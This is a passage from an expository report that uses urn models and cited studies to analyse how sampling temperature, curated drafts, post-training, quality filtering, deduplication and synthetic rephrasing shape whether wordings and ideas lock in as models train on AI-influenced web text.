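The accounts so far assume that a model writes each form about as often as the form appears in its training data, apart from chance errors and small constant biases. But selection usually affects text before it reaches the web. Users and developers can set a model to favour its most likely words, people keep the draft they like best, and developers train models to give answers that raters approve of. If selection is strong, it determines which forms win, and early chance matters only when selection favours competing forms almost equally.

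### What temperature does to the urn

When a model runs at temperature T, the software raises each of its probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. For two rival forms, one of which has a share x of the pool, the urn function is then

f(x) = x^(1/T) / [x^(1/T) + (1 − x)^(1/T)].

Suppose "email" has 60 per cent of the passages, so the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. At a sampling temperature of T = 0.8, the odds in the model's output are 1.5^1.25, or 1.66 to 1, so the model writes "email" 62.4 per cent of the time. At T = 1.25, it writes "email" only 58 per cent of the time.

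Unless T is 1, this curve meets the line f(x) = x at three points, 0, 1/2 and 1. Its slope at 1/2 is 1/T. Hill and colleagues proved a slope rule which implies that an even split is unstable when T is below 1, because the leading form tends to gain. When T is above 1, the share drifts back towards an even split.

The slope rule strictly applies only to urn functions that never reach 0 or 1, and this one reaches both at its ends. However, Franchini reviews the same curve in a model of recommendation software, where the odds of a click on one of two items depend on each item's past clicks raised to a power. If the power is above 1, all clicks eventually go to one item. A temperature of 0.8 corresponds to a power of 1.25, so after some point no new passage would use the losing form. Under a constant disadvantage, a form would instead keep appearing, but more and more rarely.

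Marchi and colleagues proved results for any number of possible outputs, measuring unevenness by the gap between the largest and smallest shares in a group of outputs. Below T = 1, the gap tends to widen, and if training errors are negligible, a single output takes over for almost every starting mix. Above T = 1, every group ends up either close to an even split or with at least one member stuck near zero. The pull towards an even split vanishes at zero, so small training errors can keep a share stuck there. A larger seed makes the even split more likely.

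They conclude that any temperature other than 1, however close, eventually destroys the seed's proportions. But this can take a very long time if developers keep old text. Near an even split, a form's lead over 50 per cent grows as the pool's size raised to the power 1/T − 1, which gives the last column of the table.

| Temperature | Output share of a form with 60 per cent of the pool | Growth of the pool needed to double a small lead |
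|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.2 per cent | twofold |
| 0.8 | 62.4 per cent | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 61.1 per cent | about 500-fold |
| 0.95 | 60.5 per cent | about 500,000-fold |
| 0.99 | 60.1 per cent | about 10^30-fold |

A temperature of 0.99 is therefore the same as 1 for practical purposes, but 0.8 is not. At 0.8, a form that starts at 60 per cent is expected to reach about 67 per cent after the pool grows tenfold, 77 per cent after it grows a hundredfold and 88 per cent after it grows a thousandfold. If each batch replaces the whole corpus, every generation raises the form's odds to the power 1/T, and the same form reaches 98 per cent in ten generations.

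Choices other than temperature can also make the curve steep. A developer who generates three answers and keeps the majority choice gets a slope of 3/2 at an even split, the same as at a temperature of 2/3. A model that always writes its most likely word turns the curve into a step, and all the new text uses the leading form.

One objection is that a model's probabilities depend on context. Suppose British pages spell "colour" with a "u" 95 per cent of the time and American pages do so 5 per cent. At T = 0.8, a model that can tell them apart writes "colour" about 97.5 per cent of the time in British contexts and 2.5 per cent in American ones. If the two kinds of page are equally common, the overall share of "colour" stays at 50 per cent. Low temperature removes the minority form within each context but leaves the variety between contexts, so x has to be a form's share of passages in similar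 contexts.

### When chance picks the winner

The form that leads in the seed usually wins, because a lead reinforces itself. At T = 0.8, a form that trails by 40 per cent to 60 per cent in a pool of ten independent passages wins in about one rerun out of five. In a pool of 100 passages, it wins in fewer than one in a hundred. The trailing form wins more often when the text is correlated. If models write large batches of equal size and the passages in a batch have a correlation of 0.1, it wins in roughly 15 per cent of reruns, no matter how large the seed is.

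A lead also reinforces itself in Arthur's model of competing technologies, where half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, so A's lead at first rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. The market tips once one technology is so far ahead that even buyers who naturally prefer the other choose it.

The lead at which each group switches determines the odds. Suppose A's natural buyers switch when B is 30 adoptions ahead, and B's natural buyers switch when A is 10 ahead. A then wins with probability 30/(30 + 10), or three quarters. If the technologies become less attractive as they spread, both groups choose the one that is behind, and the market tends toward an even split. This corresponds to a temperature above 1.

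Arthur argues that once a market has tipped, a small subsidy cannot revive the loser, and a large one may simply tip the market the other way. Similarly, at low temperature, adding a few pages that use the losing wording would not reverse the result.

### How much human text prevents it

Human inflow flattens the curve. Suppose people use two forms equally often and write a fraction h of the new text. The urn function becomes h/2 + (1 − h)f(x), where f is the temperature curve, and its slope at an even split is (1 − h)/T. This is below 1 only if

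h > 1 − T.

People must therefore write more than 20 per cent of the new text to keep an even split stable at T = 0.8, and more than half at T = 0.5. Any inflow of human-written text also keeps the urn function strictly between 0 and 1, so the theorem of Hill and colleagues applies in full.

Below the threshold there are two stable shares, one for each possible winner. The table gives them for T = 0.8.

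| Human inflow | Share of the winning form | Share of the losing form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 88 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 78 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 19 per cent | 63 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Above 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

If accumulation continues, this lock-in is stronger than in a Pólya urn. A Pólya urn with a large seed of independent passages stays close to its starting share, whereas here two runs that both start at 50 per cent can end at 88 and 12 per cent. The share can settle at only two values, rather than anywhere in a continuous range, but a small chance difference early on is enough to tip it towards one of them. With no human inflow, one form takes over completely, which is called fixation.

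Under full replacement the threshold is the same, but the dependence on history is less permanent. Each new batch adds sampling error, so the share will eventually cross from one stable level to the other. With large batches of independent documents, this may take far too long to observe.

Marchi and colleagues note that their results still hold when a limited amount of outside data arrives at each step, because they can treat its effect as part of the model's error. They do not work out how much outside data would overturn those results. Estimates for new websites and articles suggest that 50 to 65 per cent of new text is human. By the rule for two forms, that would be more than enough at T = 0.8, but the human share would be too small in a niche where models write nine tenths of the text. If models always wrote their likeliest word, the threshold would be 100 per cent, and the winner would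 end up with a 75 per cent share when half of new text was human.

Even above the threshold, low temperature slows the return to an even split. If people write 30 per cent of the new text, the pool must grow about 256-fold at T = 0.8 to halve a small gap, but only about tenfold at T = 1.

### When users choose among drafts

Temperature favours whichever form is ahead, but people who choose between drafts can favour a particular form even if it is rare. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the dataset JourneyDB contains only those that users asked to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model trains on choices like these. The paper assumes that a user sees K outputs and picks one, with each output's probability proportional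 to e^r, where r is a score for how much people like it.

For two forms and K = 2, the urn function is simple. Suppose users who see one draft with each spelling choose "email" 60 per cent of the time. The chosen draft then uses "email" with probability

x² + 0.6 × 2x(1 − x) = x + 0.2x(1 − x).

This exceeds x for every x between 0 and 1, so "email" wins in every rerun, even if it starts with 1 per cent of the corpus. With full replacement and large batches, its share climbs from 1 to 50 per cent in about 24 generations. If developers keep all old text, the pool must grow about ten-billion-fold for the same climb. A preference can therefore decide the final outcome but have little effect on the mix that anyone will see.

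Ferbach and colleagues proved that, without human text, the model's output converges to the highest-scoring outputs. Outputs that tie for the top score keep their original proportions relative to each other. The proof leaves out sampling error. In a real corpus, chance would still affect the proportions of two spellings that users like equally, as it does in the urn or under drift.

An experiment tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images, and simulated users kept 2,500 of them, favouring those with higher scores, to train the next round. When the score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident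 about some of them. Three independent runs gave similar curves, as expected under selection. Lock-in by early chance would have made the runs diverge.

Keeping old text doesn't prevent selection from removing variety in the long run. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) examined a model that fits a bell curve to all data so far, while a filter admits only the new values closest to a fixed target. The average moves to the target and the spread shrinks to zero, at a rate that follows a power of the number of generations. Their motivating example is a hospital or bank that judges synthetic data by its own narrow records. The proof assumes that the process starts close enough to the target to converge to it, so it doesn't cover a filter with several competing targets.

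### Mixed and changing tastes

Without human text, the output converges to the forms with the greatest average appeal, even when users disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows this in a model that includes differences between raters and random variation in each rater's choices. Two forms with equal appeal can coexist, but if either has even a slight advantage, it eventually displaces the other completely.

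Mixing in human text removes this fragility. Zhao and colleagues proved that the process reaches the same limit from any start if the human fraction of each training set exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of drafts users choose from. This threshold is half for two drafts and three quarters for four. For two forms and two drafts, the condition is much stricter than necessary, because any constant human inflow leaves only one stable share. Selection still moves that share, but less as the human inflow grows. If people use both spellings equally in their own writing but choose "email" in 60 per cent of mixed pairs, its share settles at 79 per cent when the human inflow is 10 per cent, and at 55 per cent when the inflow is 50 per cent.

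These results assume that tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' preferences move towards whatever the model produces. If training uses only the outputs that users chose, any output with a large enough initial advantage, both in the model and in users' tastes, takes over, which the paper calls "winner lock-in". Tastes that follow exposure have an effect like that of low temperature. Suppose users are indifferent when each spelling has half of the text, but choose "email" in 55 per cent of mixed pairs once its share is 60 per cent. If their preference changes linearly with share, the slope of the urn function at an even split is 1.25, the same as at T = 0.8.

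Wei and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 experiment from two starting preferences. With a strong initial preference for aeroplanes, the proportion of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent over 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when the initial preference was for cats. When 90 per cent of each training set was real, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

This is weaker evidence for changing tastes than it seems. Preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so the original taste still had more than 80 per cent of the weight at the end. A fixed taste for aeroplanes would also have led to aeroplanes. If repeated runs from neutral tastes produced different winners, that would be better evidence that early chance can decide the outcome.

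The experiment also goes well beyond what Wei and colleagues' theorem covers. The theorem guarantees a single outcome if the synthetic fraction is below a bound that depends on how sharply users discriminate between outputs. At the experiment's sharpness, the bound is about one part in ten billion, but the stable runs used 10 per cent synthetic data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants describe the worst case.

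In practice, both users and model owners select outputs. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-stage process in which a model's owner filters outputs for training and the public decides which ones to share. It proves that no repeated selection of this kind can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and remove dependence on the starting point. A developer who wants many forms to survive may therefore have to accept that their proportions depend on history, or give one side more influence.

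### Publishing what is common or what is correct

Selection can also preserve patterns that plain copying would lose. Riis examined models that choose each word from the few words before it, but can look several words ahead before publishing. He compared a descriptive rule, under which models publish the text they generate, with a normative rule, under which they favour text that meets a standard such as correctness or novelty.

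Riis proved that under the descriptive rule, a corpus can be stable only if the few preceding words account for all its longer patterns. At that point, looking ahead no longer changes what a model writes. The normative rule can sustain longer patterns if the standard requires something that a writer with a short memory could not produce unaided. A program, for instance, may need a closing bracket many words after the opening one. A model with a short memory will often omit the closing bracket, but if only programs that run are published, later models will still be trained on correct examples.

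He measures the surviving structure as the divergence, in bits, between the corpus's longer patterns and those that short-memory writing would produce. For models that look L steps ahead in a language of s symbols, this divergence is at most L × log₂ s, or about 4.6 bits for two steps and five symbols. In a calculation over 40 generations, it fell almost to zero under the descriptive rule and levelled off well above zero under the normative one. The proof covers standards that make good text more likely to appear, but not every filter with a sharp cut-off.

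Under the theorem, the final corpus can still depend on history. The descriptive rule allows a continuum of stable corpora, and a standard of quality still leaves ties. For example, two programs can pass the same tests with different variable names, so the tests give neither name an advantage.

A standard that has little to do with quality can also reduce variety. Riis generated text from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and filtered it only to avoid continuations that would lead to unfamiliar combinations of words. The model could use its full context for longer, but the text became more repetitive. Even a good standard has a drawback if it hides failed attempts, because later models may need them to learn how to search for a proof or fix a bug.

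### How post-training overrides the corpus

Developers apply another kind of selection before releasing a chatbot. In post-training, which follows pretraining, they adjust the model to produce answers that people rate highly. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model to predict people's ratings. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher predicted ratings on average, while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

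Ferbach and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result. An output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The odds between two forms are therefore multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards.

Suppose a model has learned from its corpus to write "email" 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores "e-mail" higher by 0.5. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of "email" fall by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and the model now writes it only 1 per cent of the time. Had the corpus share been 90 per cent, the model would still write "email" only about 6 per cent of the time. With a stronger penalty of β = 1, a corpus share of 60 per cent would fall only to 48. A weak penalty can thus let a slight preference nearly eliminate a form, leaving little trace of how the corpus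 reached its proportions.

In the same theory, one round of post-training with β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten generations in which users choose from a very large number of drafts. But the formula describes a perfectly trained model, and neither Ferbach and colleagues nor Riis measured how much of a real chatbot's wording comes from post-training.

If the reward model is indifferent between two forms, the formula leaves their odds as pretraining set them, and accidents in the corpus pass straight through. If it has a preference, the effect on lock-in depends on where the preference comes from:

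- Developers who reuse the same ratings push every generation in the same direction. The same form then wins in every rerun that uses those ratings.
- New raters or a newly trained reward model may bring new quirks each time. Each quirk affects everything the chatbot writes, so a whole batch can behave almost like a single draw from the urn, although the draw no longer follows the corpus's proportions.
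- Raters may come to like the wording that chatbots have made familiar. The feedback that Wei and colleagues describe can then make an early accident permanent.

Overriding the corpus in one model also leaves its existing text unchanged. The next model still learns from old pages and people's writing during pretraining, so developers have to apply the preference again.

### When the outcome stops depending on history

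For two forms in a growing corpus, the final share doesn't depend on history if the urn function meets the line f(x) = x at exactly one point and crosses it there from above to below. A constant preference combined with any constant human inflow satisfies this condition. Low temperature satisfies it only if there is enough human text or if people clearly favour one form.

Suppose T = 0.8, the human inflow is 10 per cent, and people use a new spelling 80 per cent of the time. The new spelling's share then settles at about 97 per cent, wherever it starts. When people use it only 60 per cent of the time, its share settles at 92 per cent if it starts above about 42 per cent, and at 16 per cent if it starts below. A spelling that most people now prefer could therefore remain rare indefinitely because it was rare when the models began generating text. In both cases, the winning form's final share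 is well above its share in human writing.

When there are more than two forms, h > 1 − T is not always enough to keep them even. With ten forms that people use equally and T = 0.8, an even split is still stable if human inflow is above 20 per cent. But at 25 per cent, there are also stable states in which one form holds about half of the passages and the other nine share the rest. If one form rises above about 18 per cent while the others remain level with one another, its share will grow to about half.

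Researchers could estimate an urn function without rerunning history. Franchini shows that it can be recovered from how a share changes as the urn grows, since f(x) is roughly a form's share of newly added text when its share of the existing text is x. If a form with 60 per cent of a corpus has 62.4 per cent of the next batch, the gain could reflect a temperature of 0.8 or people's preference for the form. Comparing many pairs of forms would help to separate these explanations, because low temperature should make whichever form leads gain, while a constant preference should favour the same form whether it leads or trails.

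## Do real training corpora meet the urn's conditions?

Developers who publish how they build their corpora keep using text from years ago, and in that respect the process resembles an urn. But they rarely draw text in proportion to how common it is, because they delete copies, rank pages by quality and add text they prompt models to write.

### Old crawls stay in use

The most detailed account is *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024. Rules about spam, length, language and repetition removed 84.6 per cent. Deleting exact copies then reduced about 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion.

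*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose training data includes web text in five European languages from FineWeb-2, a collection of 96 snapshots from summer 2013 to April 2024. Most of that period predates ChatGPT. Reusing old crawls satisfies the urn's condition that old items stay. It also delays the feedback loop, because AI-generated text published today may not enter a corpus for a year or two.

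Deduplication partly breaks the same condition. From each cluster of near-copies, Olmo 3's developers kept only the document with the latest crawl date. If a shop owner uses a chatbot to change a few words on a page, the new version replaces the old one in the corpus as well as on the web. If the chatbot rewrites the page thoroughly, the two versions are no longer near-copies, so both stay in the corpus.

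Deleting copies also changes the proportions. Suppose 600 different pages use "email" and 400 use "e-mail", but each "e-mail" page exists in two copies. "Email" appears on 43 per cent of the raw pages and 60 per cent after deduplication. Deduplication protects a corpus from a single text that someone posts a million times, but not from a million paraphrases that share a phrase, because Olmo 3's developers looked only for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more.

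*OPEN-1B* (2026) comes closer to proportional drawing. Its corpus of about 450 billion tokens combines four public sources, and the training program picks documents so that each source contributes according to its share of the tokens. The developers did no filtering or deduplication of their own, so a page that appears in both large web collections counts about twice. But those collections were already heavily filtered.

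### Filters change the odds

Quality filters are the largest departure from proportional drawing. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report describes a smaller, educational edition of FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens. A classifier scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team kept only pages that scored at least 3. This removed 92 per cent of the text.

Olmo 3's developers repeat the best pages as well as dropping the worst. They sort web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. In one example, they discard the bottom 40 per cent and use the top 5 per cent seven times. They also weight whole sources, increasing mathematical web pages from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the final mix and reducing Wikipedia and Wikibooks from 3.7 billion to 2.5 billion.

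Such weights affect a wording only if passages that use it score differently from those that use its rival, or if it is more common in some subjects than in others. Suppose a passage with "email" gets on average 1.2 times the weight of one with "e-mail". If "email" has 60 per cent of the pool, its share of the training text is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.40), or 64 per cent. Without human text, "email" would eventually displace "e-mail" in every rerun, as it would if users had a constant preference for it.

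Developers increasingly use models to judge the quality of training text. Hugging Face trained its classifier on scores that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, gave to about half a million pages. Olmo 3's classifier learned to recognise good text from examples that included WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier whose examples of good text were partly synthetic. A filter trained on chatbot answers may favour pages that read like them, which would make text in an earlier model's style more likely to enter the next model's corpus.

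Two studies make this plausible, but neither shows it for these corpora. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers can learn unintended preferences, such as one for shorter text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examined models that rank passages for search. One of them, Contriever, strongly favoured human text after training on human-written passages, scoring +96 on a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for human writing. After training on an AI-written version of the same dataset, it scored −50. If quality classifiers respond in the same way, and developers keep retraining them on newer chatbot text, the advantage will go to whatever style is common at the time. That would make the urn function steeper, as low temperature does.

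Strict filtering can leave too little text for a large training run. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a pipeline that kept only very good pages repeated its best subsets too often. The developers switched to one that admits more of the web, and trained on over 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones. Developers with large token budgets thus have a reason to move back towards proportional drawing. But some still filter strictly. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports leaving out the large medium-quality tiers of its web data altogether.

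*Olmo 3* lists the steps used to prepare its web pages, and none of them tests whether a model wrote a page. The FineWeb team knew of no foolproof test. Filters that don't test for AI text may still change its share. Visokay and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the rise in AI text since late 2021 to the least-connected sites, so a filter that favours universities and established publishers would admit less AI text, while one that favours fluent explanations might admit more.

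### Text that models write to order

Olmo 3's main training stage used 5.9 trillion tokens. Its developers call these tokens natural, meaning that nobody generated them for training, but the web pages among them may include AI text. A shorter second stage, called midtraining, used 100 billion tokens to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. About 58 per cent of those tokens came from sources labelled as synthetic. That is only about 1 per cent of the tokens in the two stages together, but the developers note that data of this kind tends to have an outsized effect on test results.

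Other developers use far more synthetic text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion of these are web text rephrased by a model, for example by turning a good page into questions and answers or giving it a more instructive tone. The report does not give the synthetic share of the largest model's 20-trillion-token mix. If all 8 trillion tokens went into the mix once, they would make up 40 per cent of it.

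A faithful rephrasing keeps a page's claims, so the balance between rival claims may survive, but the wording comes from the rephrasing model. If that model is slightly biased toward "email", the bias can enter trillions of tokens in one step. DatologyAI varied the formats and styles of its rephrasings, which reduces this effect only if the model's biases differ between them.

The table sets these practices against the urn's conditions.

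| Practice | Condition affected | Effect on a wording's share |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing old crawls | Old items stay: met | Early text keeps counting, and new text arrives late |
| Keeping only the newest near-copy | Old items stay: partly broken | Light edits replace the original wording |
| Deleting exact copies | Draws are proportional: broken for copied text | A widely copied page counts once |
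| Filtering and repeating by quality | Draws are proportional: broken | Wording on high-scoring pages gains |
| Weighting sources and subjects | Draws are proportional: broken between subjects | The share moves if subjects differ in usage |
| Rephrasing pages with one model | Draws are independent: broken | The model's habits affect the whole batch |

### AI-favoured wording in the crawls

The FineWeb team also looked for signs of ChatGPT in each Common Crawl snapshot by counting seven words and phrases that it often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note". Their combined frequency stayed roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. The team had trained 192 small models, two on each snapshot, and those trained on the latest snapshots performed well, so the new text had at least not done drastic harm.

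Bestvater and colleagues have measured similar features in English-language pages up to 2026. The first three rows of the table give occurrences per 10,000 words.

| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vocabulary, such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
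| .com pages flagged as AI-written | 1.6 per cent | 3.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent | 9.4 per cent |

Use of the AI vocabulary doubled within a year and then levelled off, while the share of pages flagged as AI more than doubled again. Em dashes became more common only after 2024. A frozen urn could produce a rise that levels off, but with the share of AI pages still growing, use of the vocabulary should have kept rising too, unless newer AI pages use those words less than older ones did or people have started to avoid them. Each generation of models seems to introduce new writing habits and lose some of the previous generation's.

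The early jump in the use of the listed words is too large for the flagged AI pages alone to explain. Between early and mid-2023, the frequency of these words rose by 9.5 per 10,000 words, while the flagged share of .com pages rose by only 1.1 percentage points. If the newly flagged pages had caused the whole rise, about one word in twelve on them would have had to come from the list. The detector may have missed many AI pages, or the mix of pages in the samples may have changed. Trends in single words are therefore weak evidence about models unless researchers control for the kind of page.

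The origin of these words is a further problem for the urn. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) compared scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT-3.5 with four datasets similar to its likely training text. Words such as "delve" and "surpass" were far more frequent in the generated abstracts than in any of the datasets. An initial check did not support a popular theory that the words came from varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, that some human raters speak. The study could not inspect the actual training data, but its results suggest that the model did not produce these words in proportion to their frequency in that data. Something after pretraining probably made them more frequent, and later post-training could make them less frequent again.

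### How alike model outputs are

The urn's behaviour also depends on whether a generation's documents are independent draws. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, asking each model 50 times. They measured how similar two answers were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On this scale, answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

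Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared time to a river.

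In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if they express different ideas. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that such pairs have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

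They also had a model label what each metaphor compares time to. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 recent models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river, and 37 different comparisons appeared. Many of the rare ones came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent chose a river, and there was less variety than if the answers had been split evenly between two comparisons. "Time" was also among the least varied of their 12 topics.

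Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. The river is an ancient metaphor, so models that use it constantly may simply be copying human writing. Studies of other tasks do have human comparisons:

- *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises tests by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tasks were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in structure.
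- *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a study of 2,200 college admissions essays, where each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.
- *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared groups of ten people with simulated groups of ten. The average distance between first ideas was 2.39 for people and 1.55 for models. Within a single session, however, people and models moved on to new categories of idea at almost the same rate.

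The last result suggests that the problem arises at the start, because separate conversations with a model begin from nearly the same few ideas. Changing the instructions helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to write as a poet, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models stayed similar.

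Shared data is one likely cause. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of that model's pretraining text comes from a collection that NVIDIA released, and most of the German-English model's web text comes from the same family of datasets. Developers also train on output from one another's models. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes text that Qwen models and GPT-4o mini rewrote.

### How many draws a batch contains

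An error shared by a whole batch reduces the effective number of draws, but similarity between answers alone does not. If 80 per cent of the comparisons for time in a corpus use a river, about 800 of a thousand independent draws will use one too. Those answers look alike, but the share of rivers across all the draws is very close to the share in the corpus.

This error is the difference between the corpus share x and the probability q that a newly trained model gives the form. If developers could retrain a model many times on the same corpus, the correlation between documents in a batch would be

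ρ = (variance of q)/(x(1 − x)).

For a form at 30 per cent, a standard deviation of 5 points in q gives a ρ of about 0.012, so even a huge batch counts as only about 84 draws. At 10 points it counts as about 21 draws, and at 20 points as about 5. The similarity scores in these studies do not show this variance, because they compare answers with each other rather than with the models' training data.

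The metaphors allow a very rough estimate of ρ. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of answers from the 43 older models in Jiang and colleagues' data and 80.5 per cent of answers from Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 newer models. Weaving appeared in 3.3 per cent of the older models' answers and 13.6 per cent of the newer models'. Treating the two groups as two generations with the same expected share gives a ρ of about 0.04 for the river and 0.07 for weaving, equivalent to roughly 27 and 15 draws. With these values, the equal-batch calculation for an urn without human text implies that the final share of a form that starts at 30 per cent would have a standard deviation of 7 to 10 percentage points across reruns.

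The estimate is unreliable because two groups are far too few, the requests differed by one word, and part of the change could be a trend. But it would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for a generation of web text to count as millions of independent draws.

Adding models adds draws only if their errors differ. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models to rate emotions as people from different cultures would. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other but only 0.47 with people's. If agreement with people were all the models had in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.47², or 0.22. Once that agreement is removed, their departures from human ratings correlate at about (0.72 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22), or 0.64.

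If errors in wording were as correlated as errors in rating emotions, ten models would count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.64), or about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise that above 1.6. But ratings of emotions may be a poor guide to wording. Also, a departure that all models share in every generation contributes to lock-in only if it began as an accident that later models inherited.

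### When people copy the machine

The calculations with human inflow assumed that people write independently of the models. That is now hard to guarantee, even in research. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three of their requests, but left the answers out because they suspected that models had written most of them. People can also absorb a model's ideas without pasting its text. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each produced more ideas than other participants, but different users' ideas were more alike because the model had suggested similar things to all of them.

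Suppose people copy a fraction c of their usage from the corpus and otherwise use a form with their independent probability p. A new human document then uses the form with probability (1 − c)p + cx. Putting this into the urn function gives

f(x) = h(1 − c)p + [1 − h(1 − c)]x.

This is the earlier function with h(1 − c) in place of h. The share still returns to p for any c below 1, but more slowly. The table assumes that people write half of the new text.

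| Copied fraction c | Effective human inflow | Gap left when the pool has grown tenfold | Growth needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 32 per cent | fourfold |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 per cent | about sixfold |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 56 per cent | 16-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 79 per cent | about a thousandfold |

An effective inflow of one half is also the threshold below which early chance events continue to dominate the random part of the gap. If people write 65 per cent of new text, copying just 23 per cent of their usage lowers the effective inflow to that threshold.

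Copying can also bring back two stable shares when models run at low temperature. At T = 0.8, a human inflow of 25 per cent is enough to keep two equally popular forms at equal shares if people write independently. If people copy more than a quarter of their usage, one form becomes more common than the other.

These results treat p as fixed. If people adopt a word as a habit, p changes, and lock-in returns even with plenty of human text. Suppose a form has a 50 per cent share of a pool of ten equal batches, while people use it 30 per cent of the time. People write half of each new batch, and in every generation their usage moves 5 per cent of the way towards the form's share of the pool. Both shares then settle at about 43 per cent. If the pool had started at 30 per cent, both would have stayed there, so the chance rise to 50 per cent has permanently changed how people write.

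People may also react against a word. Once readers treat "delve" as a sign of machine writing, careful writers have a reason to avoid it and developers to train it out of their models. In the formula, c is then negative, so the effective human inflow is larger than h and the share returns to p faster. This could have contributed to the levelling-off that Bestvater and colleagues found, but their counts combine human and AI pages, so they cannot separate writers' choices from developers'. People also have to notice a word before they react to it, and they are less likely to notice a small rise in an ordinary word or in a particular way of summarising an event.

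To estimate c, researchers need a form's frequency in new text that people certainly wrote. For example, if a word appeared 10 times per million words in human text before ChatGPT, and now appears 14 times per million in new human text and 30 times per million in the corpus, then c is (14 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.2. AI detectors are a poor way to find human text because they tend to reject writing by people who have adopted AI-favoured wording, which makes the estimate of c too low. Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers can't paste a chatbot's answer into it.

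### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study beliefs rather than wording. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. This is closer to fixation. They hypothesize that models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, and that people then become more confident in those beliefs, until a population settles on a false one.

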